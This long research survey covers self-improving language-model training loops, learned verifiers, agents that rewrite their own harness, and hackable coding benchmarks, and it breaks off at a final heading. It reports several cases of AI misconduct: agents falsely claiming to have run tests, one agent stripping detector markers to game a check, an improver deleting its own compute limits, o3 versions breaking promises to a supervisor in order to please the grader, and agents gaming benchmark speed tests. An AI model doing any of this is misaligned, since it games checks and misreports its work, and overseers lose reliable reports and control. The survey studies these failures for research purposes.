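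In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but it gave 0 as its final answer and still earned full reward. The same thing happened on another problem, where it derived the right formula for the speed of a wheel and then answered 0.

A simple theory, which treats each question separately, predicts that if a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, rewarding its most common answer will eventually make it always give the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that training converges on whichever answer was most likely at the start. An experiment in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed this pattern on very difficult competition problems, where nearly all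 of a small model's most common answers were wrong. During training, its answers became almost unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero.

But this theory can't explain the early gains, because it doesn't allow a wrong majority to become right. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong majorities on held-out problems turned right about three times as often as sampling chance alone would produce. In the first training batch, they examined 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong. The update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of the wrong reward.

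Wrong majorities do little harm while they are unrelated to one another. Their account suggests that the gains should end once the model learns an error that is rewarded on every question, such as always answering 0. Their run with majority rewards did not collapse, although the model trained on real answers ended with more correct majorities on held-out problems.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority accuracy fell sharply after an early peak, especially on harder questions. With Zhang's majority filter, accuracy fell only one point after its peak, probably because the model could already solve most of the school problems. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at the peak, but finding it requires a small set of questions with known answers.

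Another option is to check the votes with an external tool. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes giving more weight to answers that pass the check, which can overturn a false majority before the model trains on it.

### A setter and a solver

A loop can generate its own questions as well as answers. In R-Zero, one copy of a model, the setter, writes mathematics questions, and another, the solver, answers them. The setter receives the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers to a question agree, which suggests that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. The solver then trains on questions with moderate agreement, with the majority answer treated as correct.

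In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds, starting from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% at the start to 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

One cause was invalid questions, such as those with missing or contradictory conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of a sample to be valid in round one, but only 39.5% in round five. The filter made this worse because questions with no proper answer tend to produce disagreement, which the filter cannot distinguish from difficulty. Only 27.6% of the questions it kept in round five were valid.

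To test whether invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. The model being trained reached 49.9% with the repaired set and 46.5% with the original, which was hardly better than no training.

The setter also produced repetitive questions. By round five, three types made up 59.5% of a sample. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, so the setter could avoid most of the penalty by rephrasing. The most common type appeared in 22 separate groups.

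Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses an unchanging copy of the original model to look for repeats. With these changes, the score was highest in round ten, at 51.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples from which the solver learned to recognise invalid questions, but R-Quest needed no further help from a stronger model once the loop was running.

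*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports the same pattern in a loop that trains models to work with images. Most scores peaked in round five or six of eight and then fell along with the quality of the training questions.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable setter can also halt progress, by keeping the solver at the success rate that maximizes the setter's reward without teaching the solver anything useful. A yes-or-no question about a hidden coin toss would do this, since the solver would be right half the time however long it trained.

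Some systems use a program to compute the right answer instead of taking the majority answer. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), models learn from simulated scenes to answer questions about video, and running the simulation gives the correct answers. Majority voting would have mislabelled 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight answers agreed on the same wrong option, so a filter based on agreement would have kept them. With computed answers, the larger solver's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 25.9% to 42.8%.

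### The over-optimisation curve

When no program can compute the answer, developers often use a learned verifier, a model trained to predict how good an answer is. In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran a loop that optimised against such a verifier without updating it. The verifier's score kept rising, but true quality rose and then fell.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reproduced this curve on a task where true quality could be computed exactly. The task was to find a short program, made of operations such as "add 1" and "double", that produced the right outputs for eight inputs. The learned verifier counted operations and pairs of operations but never ran the program. Reddy and Karmakar generated N random candidates, kept the one the verifier scored highest, and measured the share of outputs it got right.

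A random program got about 8% right. When the researchers chose the best of 2,048 candidates by running them, the figure rose to 83%. When they used the learned verifier to choose instead, true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 10%, although the verifier's score kept rising.

An imperfect verifier does not always cause a decline. If true quality and the verifier's score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the expected quality of the best of N candidates is approximately

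ρ · √(2 ln N)

standard deviations above average when N is large. With a ρ of 0.5, each search gains half as much as it would with a perfect verifier, but quality never falls. A fall requires the relationship to break down among the highest scores, where a search through many candidates ends up. In a second experiment, with about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

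### Models that learn to please the grader

Even when the grader makes few mistakes, a high score does not show whether the model has learned to attempt the task or to work out what the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards doing the task properly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with the two preferences swapped.

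Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted, even though leadership wanted the opposite. A similar change appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

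They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. When the documents put users and leadership in conflict, the results changed much less. If later versions had only learned the documents better, the results should have changed by a similar amount in both kinds of conflict. However, all the versions came from one training run, and the increase was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed in the other two.

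Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In one open OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader's preferences in code changed its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after. A loop's score would not reveal this change, because a model that optimises for the grader's approval can score as well as one that optimises for doing the task.

### Training and correcting the verifier

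Zhang's step checks work only where a program can recalculate the reasoning. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, instead train a language model to find errors. A model often can't find the flaw in a solution by itself but can when given a correct one. So they train the verifier to give the same feedback without a correct solution as it would give with one.

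With the trained verifier, repeated revision reached 21.0% accuracy on science problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had never solved in the initial tests, compared with 2.1% with an untrained verifier. The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

Wu and Raghunathan then used the verifier during training. They took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, let it revise its answers using the verifier's feedback, and then based the reward on an answer key. The model's first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems, without a verifier, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of further ordinary training brought no gain, so the model could still learn after ordinary training had stopped helping.

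Most of that gain did not require the better verifier. Averaged over the hard problems and an even harder set, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the model used its own feedback during training, and to 31.2% when it used the trained verifier's. The verifier made more difference when the model could also revise its answers during the test, raising final accuracy from 39.4% to 43.3%. The researchers ran only one round of this training, so it is unknown whether a second would add anything.

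A learned verifier can also be corrected while the loop runs. Reddy and Karmakar trained a model to write programs, using a learned verifier for the reward. When they left the verifier unchanged, its scores rose while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. When they instead ran a tenth of the programs during training and used the results to update the verifier, the reward from running the programs was six times as high as with the unchanged verifier. If the 90% fall was from the starting level, the reward would still have fallen by about 40% with the updated verifier.

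Reddy and Karmakar also used the same budget for updates based on a language model's judgments, and these worked less well than updates based on the results of running the programs, so updating alone was not enough.

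## Experiments in which an agent rewrites its own code

An agent can improve without retraining by rewriting its own harness, the code that surrounds its model. The loop tests each new version on a set of tasks and favours the versions that score well. In published experiments, scores have risen by between 0 and 100 percentage points. Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement carries over to other tasks, and whether spending the same money on several attempts at each task by the original agent would have raised scores more.

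### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) started from a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions of the code, and returns the one that scores highest. In each round, the improver received its own code to improve. Each version's score measured how well it improved solutions to a separate puzzle, learning from partly mislabelled examples whether a hidden subset of ten bits contains an odd number of ones.

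With GPT-4, the average score on new instances of the puzzle rose over the rounds, but with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell. The loop and the scoring were the same, so whether the score rose or fell depended on the model that proposed the changes. One of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs was also tried on five other tasks and beat the starting version on all of them, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a standard logic problem and from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

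Early attempts also showed why a loop's limits should be kept outside the code it can edit. The researchers first wrote the limits on computation into the improver's own prompt, but the improver deleted them in later rounds. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a complete coding agent rewrite its own code. Their loop keeps an archive of agents and picks a parent from it in each round, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one several rounds later.

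After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full system beat a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting and another that always built on the latest agent. These scores come from the same benchmarks that guided the search, although the new features reportedly also helped with other models and tasks.

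Some agents claimed to have run tests that they had not run. When the researchers set the loop to reduce these false claims, one agent gamed the check and raised its score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents better at coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. That need not be true, as Zelikman and colleagues had noted about their improver. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead rates an agent by how well its descendants do, so an agent with a modest score of its own can still be a preferred parent.

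### AIDE² and its two loops

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², the most detailed experiment so far. All five researchers work at Weco AI, which makes the agent, and four of them also built SpecBench.

AIDE² has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on one task, such as training a prediction model, writing a heuristic for a combinatorial puzzle or improving another agent's harness. It tries one solution after another, sees a visible score for each, and submits one when it has spent a fixed sum of money. That solution then receives a hidden score, based on data the agent never sees. The agent's grade is its average hidden score over all the tasks.

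In the outer loop, a second agent, the improver, reads the earlier research agents and their grades and rewrites the code of the best one. The loop keeps the new version only if its grade is higher. The fixed budget stops a rewrite from getting a higher grade just by using a larger budget.

The research agent started as a stripped-down version of AIDE, Weco's older open agent, and used Gemini 3 Flash. The improver was Weco's production agent, built over two years of human work, and used the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. In eight days the improver made 99 proposals. Seven were accepted, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and they raised the research agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent's grade was 0.749. In two further runs, two and four proposals were accepted.

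Hidden scores filtered out some overfitting. About a quarter of the graded proposals that the loop rejected had beaten the current best on the visible scores. But the outer loop compared many candidates on the same hidden scores, so its winners benefited partly from luck. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within noise, and the seven accepted rewrites gained about 0.011 each on average, so some of them may not have been real improvements.

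### Results on outside benchmarks

For this reason, the researchers also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research tasks in existing codebases. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used for selection. The table shows the averages and standard errors.

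| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest rating) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in skill) | FML-Bench (improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| After step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

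The rewritten agents clearly beat the starting agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. On the weather task, they beat it in all three runs, each time by finding the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods. The two other agents found that kind of change at most once.

The comparison with two years of human work is less clear. On FML-Bench, the final agent and the production agent are level. On ALE-Bench, the final agent is far ahead, but the production agent is no better than the stripped-down agent, so it is a weak baseline.

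Nearly all the progress on these benchmarks came in the first half of the run. The grade continued to rise between steps 47 and 85, but ALE-Bench was the only benchmark whose score rose by more than the margin of error. All the outside tests used agents from a single run, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between runs.

### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent has five styles of solution, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites. It rates each style by its past results, adds a bonus for styles it has rarely tried, and usually chooses the one with the highest total. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution so far in a different style, in case the current line of work has stalled.

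The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into each prompt, so its prompts kept growing, and some of its runs ended early because the text no longer fitted into the model. The final agent uses a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times smaller on MLE-Bench and 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench. When money is the limit, shorter prompts allow more attempts, so part of the gain probably comes from cheaper attempts.

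One rule in the new code lowers the rating of solutions with suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed it over the outside runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They say they don't know which parts of the final agent are responsible for its performance.

The final agent also includes a patch for a fault in one task's hidden scoring script, which crashed on every test case if a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop fixed the fault and did not exploit it. The repair seems reasonable, but it means that an agent's code could affect the scoring that decided whether to keep that agent. Part of the rise in the grade might come from the patch.

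### Less gaming

The researchers also measured gaming on a kind of task not used for selection, namely writing faster code for graphics processors. As in their earlier study of such code, they compared each routine's speed when run alone, which the agent saw, with its effect on training a complete model. They counted a case as gaming if the routine seemed at least slightly faster alone but crashed or lost more than half of that gain in real training.

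The gaming rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% after step 47 and 32% after step 85. The production agent's rate was 39%. Out of 38 cases, the starting agent gamed about 21, the production agent 15 and the final agent 12. The three-case difference between the final and production agents could easily be chance. As in the earlier study, the measure may count some honest work as gaming when it involves routines that take up little of the training time.

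Still, a fall of this size is encouraging in a loop that selects only for scores. A likely reason is that the loop selected agents by their hidden scores. An agent that tunes its solutions to the visible score gets a poor hidden score, so the loop tends to discard it. The final agent's prompts also include a one-sentence reminder that the real score comes from data it can't see, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this reminder from that of the other changes.

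### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

Although the paper calls the process recursive, only the research agent improved, and the agent that rewrote it stayed the same for the whole run. For improvement to accelerate, the rewritten agent would also have to be better at rewriting agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agent from step 47 as an improver. It and the production agent each ran the outer loop three times for 50 steps, from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 with the new improver and 0.782 with the production agent. The new improver reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have cost too much.

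Both averages are also close to the main run's final grade of 0.778, as one would expect if the grade levels off at around 0.78 on these tasks whichever agent does the rewriting. Six short runs are too few to establish this, but they show no sign of acceleration.

### The same budget spent on repeated attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether rewriting an agent's harness works better than giving the original agent more attempts. They tested three models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Every method got five attempts per task. The agent could make five independent attempts, revise one attempt four times, or rewrite its harness between attempts. The rewritten harness was either shared by all tasks or specific to each task.

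In one experiment the agent had no tests and had to judge its own work. In another, it could run each task's tests after every attempt. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
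| One evolving harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate evolving harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The shared harness scored lowest of the five-attempt methods in both experiments. Without tests, it did slightly worse than the original harness with a single attempt, and for GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

This comparison could be unfair to harness evolution, because a better harness is paid for once and then helps with every later task, while repeated attempts cost money on each new task. Wang and colleagues checked this by evolving a harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version with 10 more, and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, so on this benchmark the evolved harness brought no lasting benefit to justify its cost.

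The results were very different with long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, and its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number a person needs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it revised its play with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could also edit its memory, and 77.5 when it could also edit its tools and other parts of the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three conditions. The agents wrote tools that helped them explore, for example by comparing two successive images of the game. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to the full 100.

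These games limited the agent to 2,000 actions but didn't limit its computation between actions. Five other games, from a benchmark called EdgeBench, had a 12-hour limit that covered everything the agent did. Rewriting the harness still helped in those games, but by less. The average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

In all these games the agent rewrote its harness for one game at a time. The results therefore show that an agent can adapt its tools to a long, unfamiliar task, but not that it can build a harness that is better in general. The evolving harness on Terminal-Bench did not become better in general.

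### Splitting a gain into its sources

Held-out tests measure how much of a gain carries over but not where it came from. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for splitting a gain into three parts. Suppose an agent scores 40% with its original harness and 70% with the evolved one. The researchers rerun the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example by sampling several answers and taking a vote, and it scores 46%. They also remove every shortcut they can find from the evolved harness, and its score drops to 52%.

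| Source of the 30-point gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 70 − 52 | 18 |
| Extra computation | 46 − 40 | 6 |
| Remainder | 52 − 46 | 6 |

An AI agent looks for shortcuts, and a person checks the ones it proposes. They may have missed some, so the improvement left after excluding the known shortcuts is an upper limit on general improvement.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method, and 21 had gains too large to be noise. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, but these shares differed greatly between benchmarks. The next table groups the 21 results by benchmark.

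| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overfitting on LiveMath came from a flaw in the benchmark. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times. Three evolution methods found this pattern and added an instruction for the agent to choose such options. The held-out questions have the same flaw, so a held-out test doesn't expose it. With one evolved harness, a very small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had such an option,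 but only 22 of the other 71.

In ALFWorld, an agent has to do things like heat a tomato and put it on a table. The evolving harness for a model with 0.8 billion parameters grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and scored 100% without ever calling the model. The code recognised the fixed wording of the tasks, looked up where each object was likely to be, and followed stored steps, such as using the microwave to heat things.

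Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the specification. The program also did almost perfectly on held-out games, including types of task excluded from the search. For someone who only wants a program that plays ALFWorld, it would be an excellent result that takes very little compute to run. Ding and colleagues count it as overfitting because the program relies on fixed phrases and would probably fail if the wording changed. They suggest that the knowledge came from Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harness and may have already known the benchmark. The score doesn't measure the small model's ability, because that model took no part.

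The large remainder on SWE-bench may not all be general improvement. For two of the five models, the method detected no shortcuts and no extra computation, so it counted the entire gain as possible general improvement. Yet both models did worse on held-out tasks with the evolved harness than with the original. Their gains on the search tasks were modest, at 8 and 12.5 points, and may have been partly due to luck in choosing the best of many versions.

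### Whether the results conflict

Srikanth and colleagues found gains that carried over to other benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found none on Terminal-Bench, and Ding and colleagues attributed most gains to overfitting or extra computation. I think these findings are compatible, because the experiments differ in ways that should affect the results.

One difference is the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the agents already solved about two thirds of the tasks with only a command line, and each attempt either passed or failed. Most AIDE² tasks have scores that can keep rising in small steps, so the loop can detect small improvements. Scores in the long games can also rise this way, and rewriting the harness helped there too.

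The experiments also used different selection rules. AIDE² selected agents by their hidden scores on a mixture of tasks that no single trick could solve. In most of Ding and colleagues' experiments, the method selected the harness with the highest score on the same tasks it had been analyzing, and two of the four benchmarks had easily exploited patterns.

The baselines differ as well. Wang and colleagues' main objection is that repeated attempts would do as well as a new harness. This objection has less force against AIDE², because its starting agent already makes repeated attempts until it has spent its budget. The rewritten agent beat it on the same budget, but that budget excludes the cost of finding the new agent, which involved grading almost a hundred versions over eight days. Wang and colleagues include the cost of the search. The right comparison depends on how often people will use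 the finished agent.

Wang and colleagues ran the evolution method for only five rounds and switched off the part that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere. They switched it off to avoid importing solutions already tuned to the benchmark, but this may have weakened the method. Another team ran the same method for 20 rounds on SWE-bench Verified and found a small gain of 3.1 points on held-out tasks.

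These results would actually conflict only if one of these teams repeated another's experiment and got a different answer. Nobody has yet applied Ding and colleagues' method to AIDE², for example. The outside benchmarks make crude shortcuts unlikely for AIDE², since a stored answer for one task would be useless on a weather model.

### Validation tasks and rollback

The simplest safeguard is to choose the final harness by its score on separate validation tasks. Ding and colleagues tried this in 16 combinations, and it improved the held-out result in 10 and worsened it in 6. The average held-out score rose by 8.5 points on SWE-bench but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, because the validation questions contained the same flaw as the other questions. Validation sets are also often tiny. LiveMath had 18 validation questions, so one lucky answer raises the score by more than five points.

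Some loops also undo harmful changes. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), one model controlled a simulated robot and another wrote skills and notes for it. Each round tested the new skills in five layouts of a task. If the robot had at least two fewer successes than in the best earlier round, the loop went back to that round's skills.

The margin of two keeps the loop from reacting to every chance failure. A harmful change that loses one success in five can therefore stay. But the loop always compares each round with the best one so far, so such losses can't add up over several rounds.

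### Rejecting edits that fit one task

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter safeguard by forbidding any edit that names a particular task, test or function, and any code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. This leaves only general rules that an agent could apply to a task it has never seen. The safeguard resembles the capacity limit in the theorem by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, though it is informal, because it excludes harnesses that simply store answers.

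They evolved a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. The table shows the results as they added the parts of their method one at a time. The comparison method is the one Wang and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench.

| Harness | Rounds | 50 tasks used for evolution | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Comparison method | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% |
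| Ban on task-specific edits | 2 | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Ban, plus the agent's own comments | 12 | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Ban, comments and separate editing | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The ban alone produced most of the held-out gain. In the next step, the agent also reported after each failure the problems it had with the harness. This feedback raised the score on the evolution tasks by four points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6, even though the ban was still in force. The final step, editing the code and the written guidance separately and then merging the useful changes, brought the held-out score back up.

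The evolved harness also raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model it had never been used with, from 70.2% to 73.6% on the held-out tasks. But the original harness was only a command line and a short prompt, so some of these gains may come from rediscovering what human engineers already do. The experiment also didn't compare the evolved harness with repeated attempts at equal cost.

The ban in this experiment is part of the improver's instructions, so the improver has to enforce it on itself. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a program for enforcement instead. They used a loop to improve Veritas, a harness that writes verifiers for tasks that have none. Before each test, a simple check rejected edits that named a task or benchmark, copied words from a reference solution, touched forbidden files or added unexplained numbers.

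Of 32 rounds, only four led to a change that the loop kept. The rules for acceptance became stricter over time:

| Rounds | Who proposed the edits | Condition for keeping an edit | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | A model | Better on average in validation, worse on no benchmark | 2 |
| 12–25 | The researchers | Gain larger than the noise, confirmed by a second run | 2, each for one benchmark |
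| 26–32 | The researchers, except for one round | Statistical test, confirmed by a second run | 0 |

The loop thus settled early, but the reason is unclear. The easy improvements may have been used up, or the later rules may have rejected real improvements. The two edits from the first period were also never tested statistically. The loop was only partly self-improving, since people designed the edits in 20 of the 32 rounds. Two of the three main features of Veritas (a list of the evidence a verifier will see and a library of unwritten rules) took their final form outside the loop.

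Veritas's verifiers agreed with the official ones more closely than those of seven other harnesses when all used the same model. But on Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so a self-improving loop that relied on them would reject many correct candidates. No other such loop has used them yet.

### Hiding the success criteria

The robot experiment by Huang and colleagues tested another safeguard, keeping the improver from reading the verifier's criteria. In one condition, the learner saw only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it could also read the success criteria's code and see partial scores. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot in both conditions and never saw the criteria.

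For 16 of the 25 tasks, the criteria didn't match the instruction. For example, one instruction asks the robot to press buttons according to a number, but doesn't mention that the robot must also press a blue button exactly twice between two groups of red presses, which the criteria require. The researchers wrote new criteria for these 16 tasks that check only what the instruction asks for, and judged the same attempts by both versions.

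| Skills written by a learner that | Original criteria | Criteria that match the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| saw only success or failure | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| also read the original criteria | 51.6% | 45.0% |

Reading the criteria seemed to almost double the success rate, but the advantage disappeared when the criteria matched the instruction. On the button task, the learner that had read the criteria produced skills that succeeded in all 20 layouts under the original criteria and in none under the new ones. On the nine tasks where the criteria and instruction had agreed from the start, success rates were similar, at 80.6% with the criteria and 83.3% without.

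The researchers also gave a learner access to the new criteria for ten of the tasks. Its skills succeeded 65.0% of the time by those criteria and 13.5% by the original ones. The second rate is much lower because the original criteria contain rules that the learner had no way to learn.

Hiding the criteria made the score more trustworthy, but it did not make the robot much better at the instructed tasks, since the difference between 47.2% and 45.0% is within chance variation. It may also have led to more general skills. About a third of the notes by the learner that read the criteria referred to the criteria code, which is useless on another task. On ten new tasks, the robot succeeded in 65 of 200 attempts without any learned skills, in 71 with the skills of the learner that read the criteria, and in 80 with the skills of the learner that saw only success or failure.

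The original criteria may be right. If the people who wrote the button task want two blue presses, a robot that leaves them out has failed, and a learner that reads the rule has learned something useful. Huang and colleagues argue that such a rule belongs in the instruction, where the robot would see it too.

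## Records of real use and surveys of the literature

In everyday work, the tasks, the models and the people supervising the loop all vary together, so almost every pattern in the records has more than one possible cause.

### Development sessions with and without AI

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who proved that gains on a bounded score must shrink, also analysed logs from an enterprise software company. The logs contained 1,211 commits (saved sets of changes) that programmers had made with an AI agent. The researchers counted a run of commits less than four hours apart as one session, which gave 401 sessions. For each commit, they added up the lines inserted and deleted.

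In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of changed code fell from commit to commit. In the median session, the late commits were about half as large as the early ones. The decline disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the commits, so a few large commits alone didn't cause it. But about half the sessions had only one commit, and only 70 had five or more.

Changes also shrank over the course of 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools, so shrinking changes alone don't show that a loop is approaching a fixed point, although such a loop would be expected to produce them. In a simple fit, each commit in the sessions without AI was 86% as large as the one before, compared with 77% in the AI sessions. At those rates, the fifth commit is 55% as large as the first without AI and 35% as large with it.

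Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had suggested that an agent's changes shrink because a frozen model with fixed tools can reach only a fixed set of edits. But the earlier programmers worked without a frozen model, and their commits also shrank. People tend to write most of a feature first and then correct details, which could produce the pattern in both groups. The suggestion could still be right, but the shrinking commits aren't evidence for it. The steeper decline with AI isn't evidence either, because the two groups come from different periods, and an agent that writes more code in its first commit would show a steeper decline without being near any limit.

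The researchers also looked for signs that better models can achieve more. They compared the share of changed code that remained as net growth in sessions using Claude Opus and in sessions using the less capable Claude Sonnet. It was about 55% for both. But developers chose the model themselves and often used Opus for planning, so Opus may have been given the harder work. Line counts also don't show whether the code works.

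### Wrong patches that pass real test suites

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined test suites that developers use to train and rank coding agents. For each of 49 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a language model read the report, the tests and usually part of the official fix, then wrote up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the passing patches and the official fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the official fix.

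The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of the tasks were hackable. Rajan later found that on three of those 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by submitting the official fix, and lowered the figure to 22.4%. A stronger attacker then raised it again:

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug report |
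|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Some of the patches may be valid alternatives to the official fix, so the last column is safer to rely on. Others are plainly wrong, such as a patch that applies security settings only to the exact file names in the test. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be quite different.

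It is less certain that weak tests inflate public scores. The first version reported that 134 public submissions did 14.1 percentage points better on hackable tasks, but random sets of equally difficult tasks produced a gap that large 8% of the time. For the 28 tasks that the stronger attacker could hack in its first run, the gap was 28.6 points, far more than chance would explain. But the gap was nearly as large, 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks on which the attacker got any patch to pass, right or wrong. So most of the gap arises because some tasks are easier to pass by any route, including an honest one. A further effect remained when three attacker runs were pooled, which Rajan calls real but modest.

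### What agents submit

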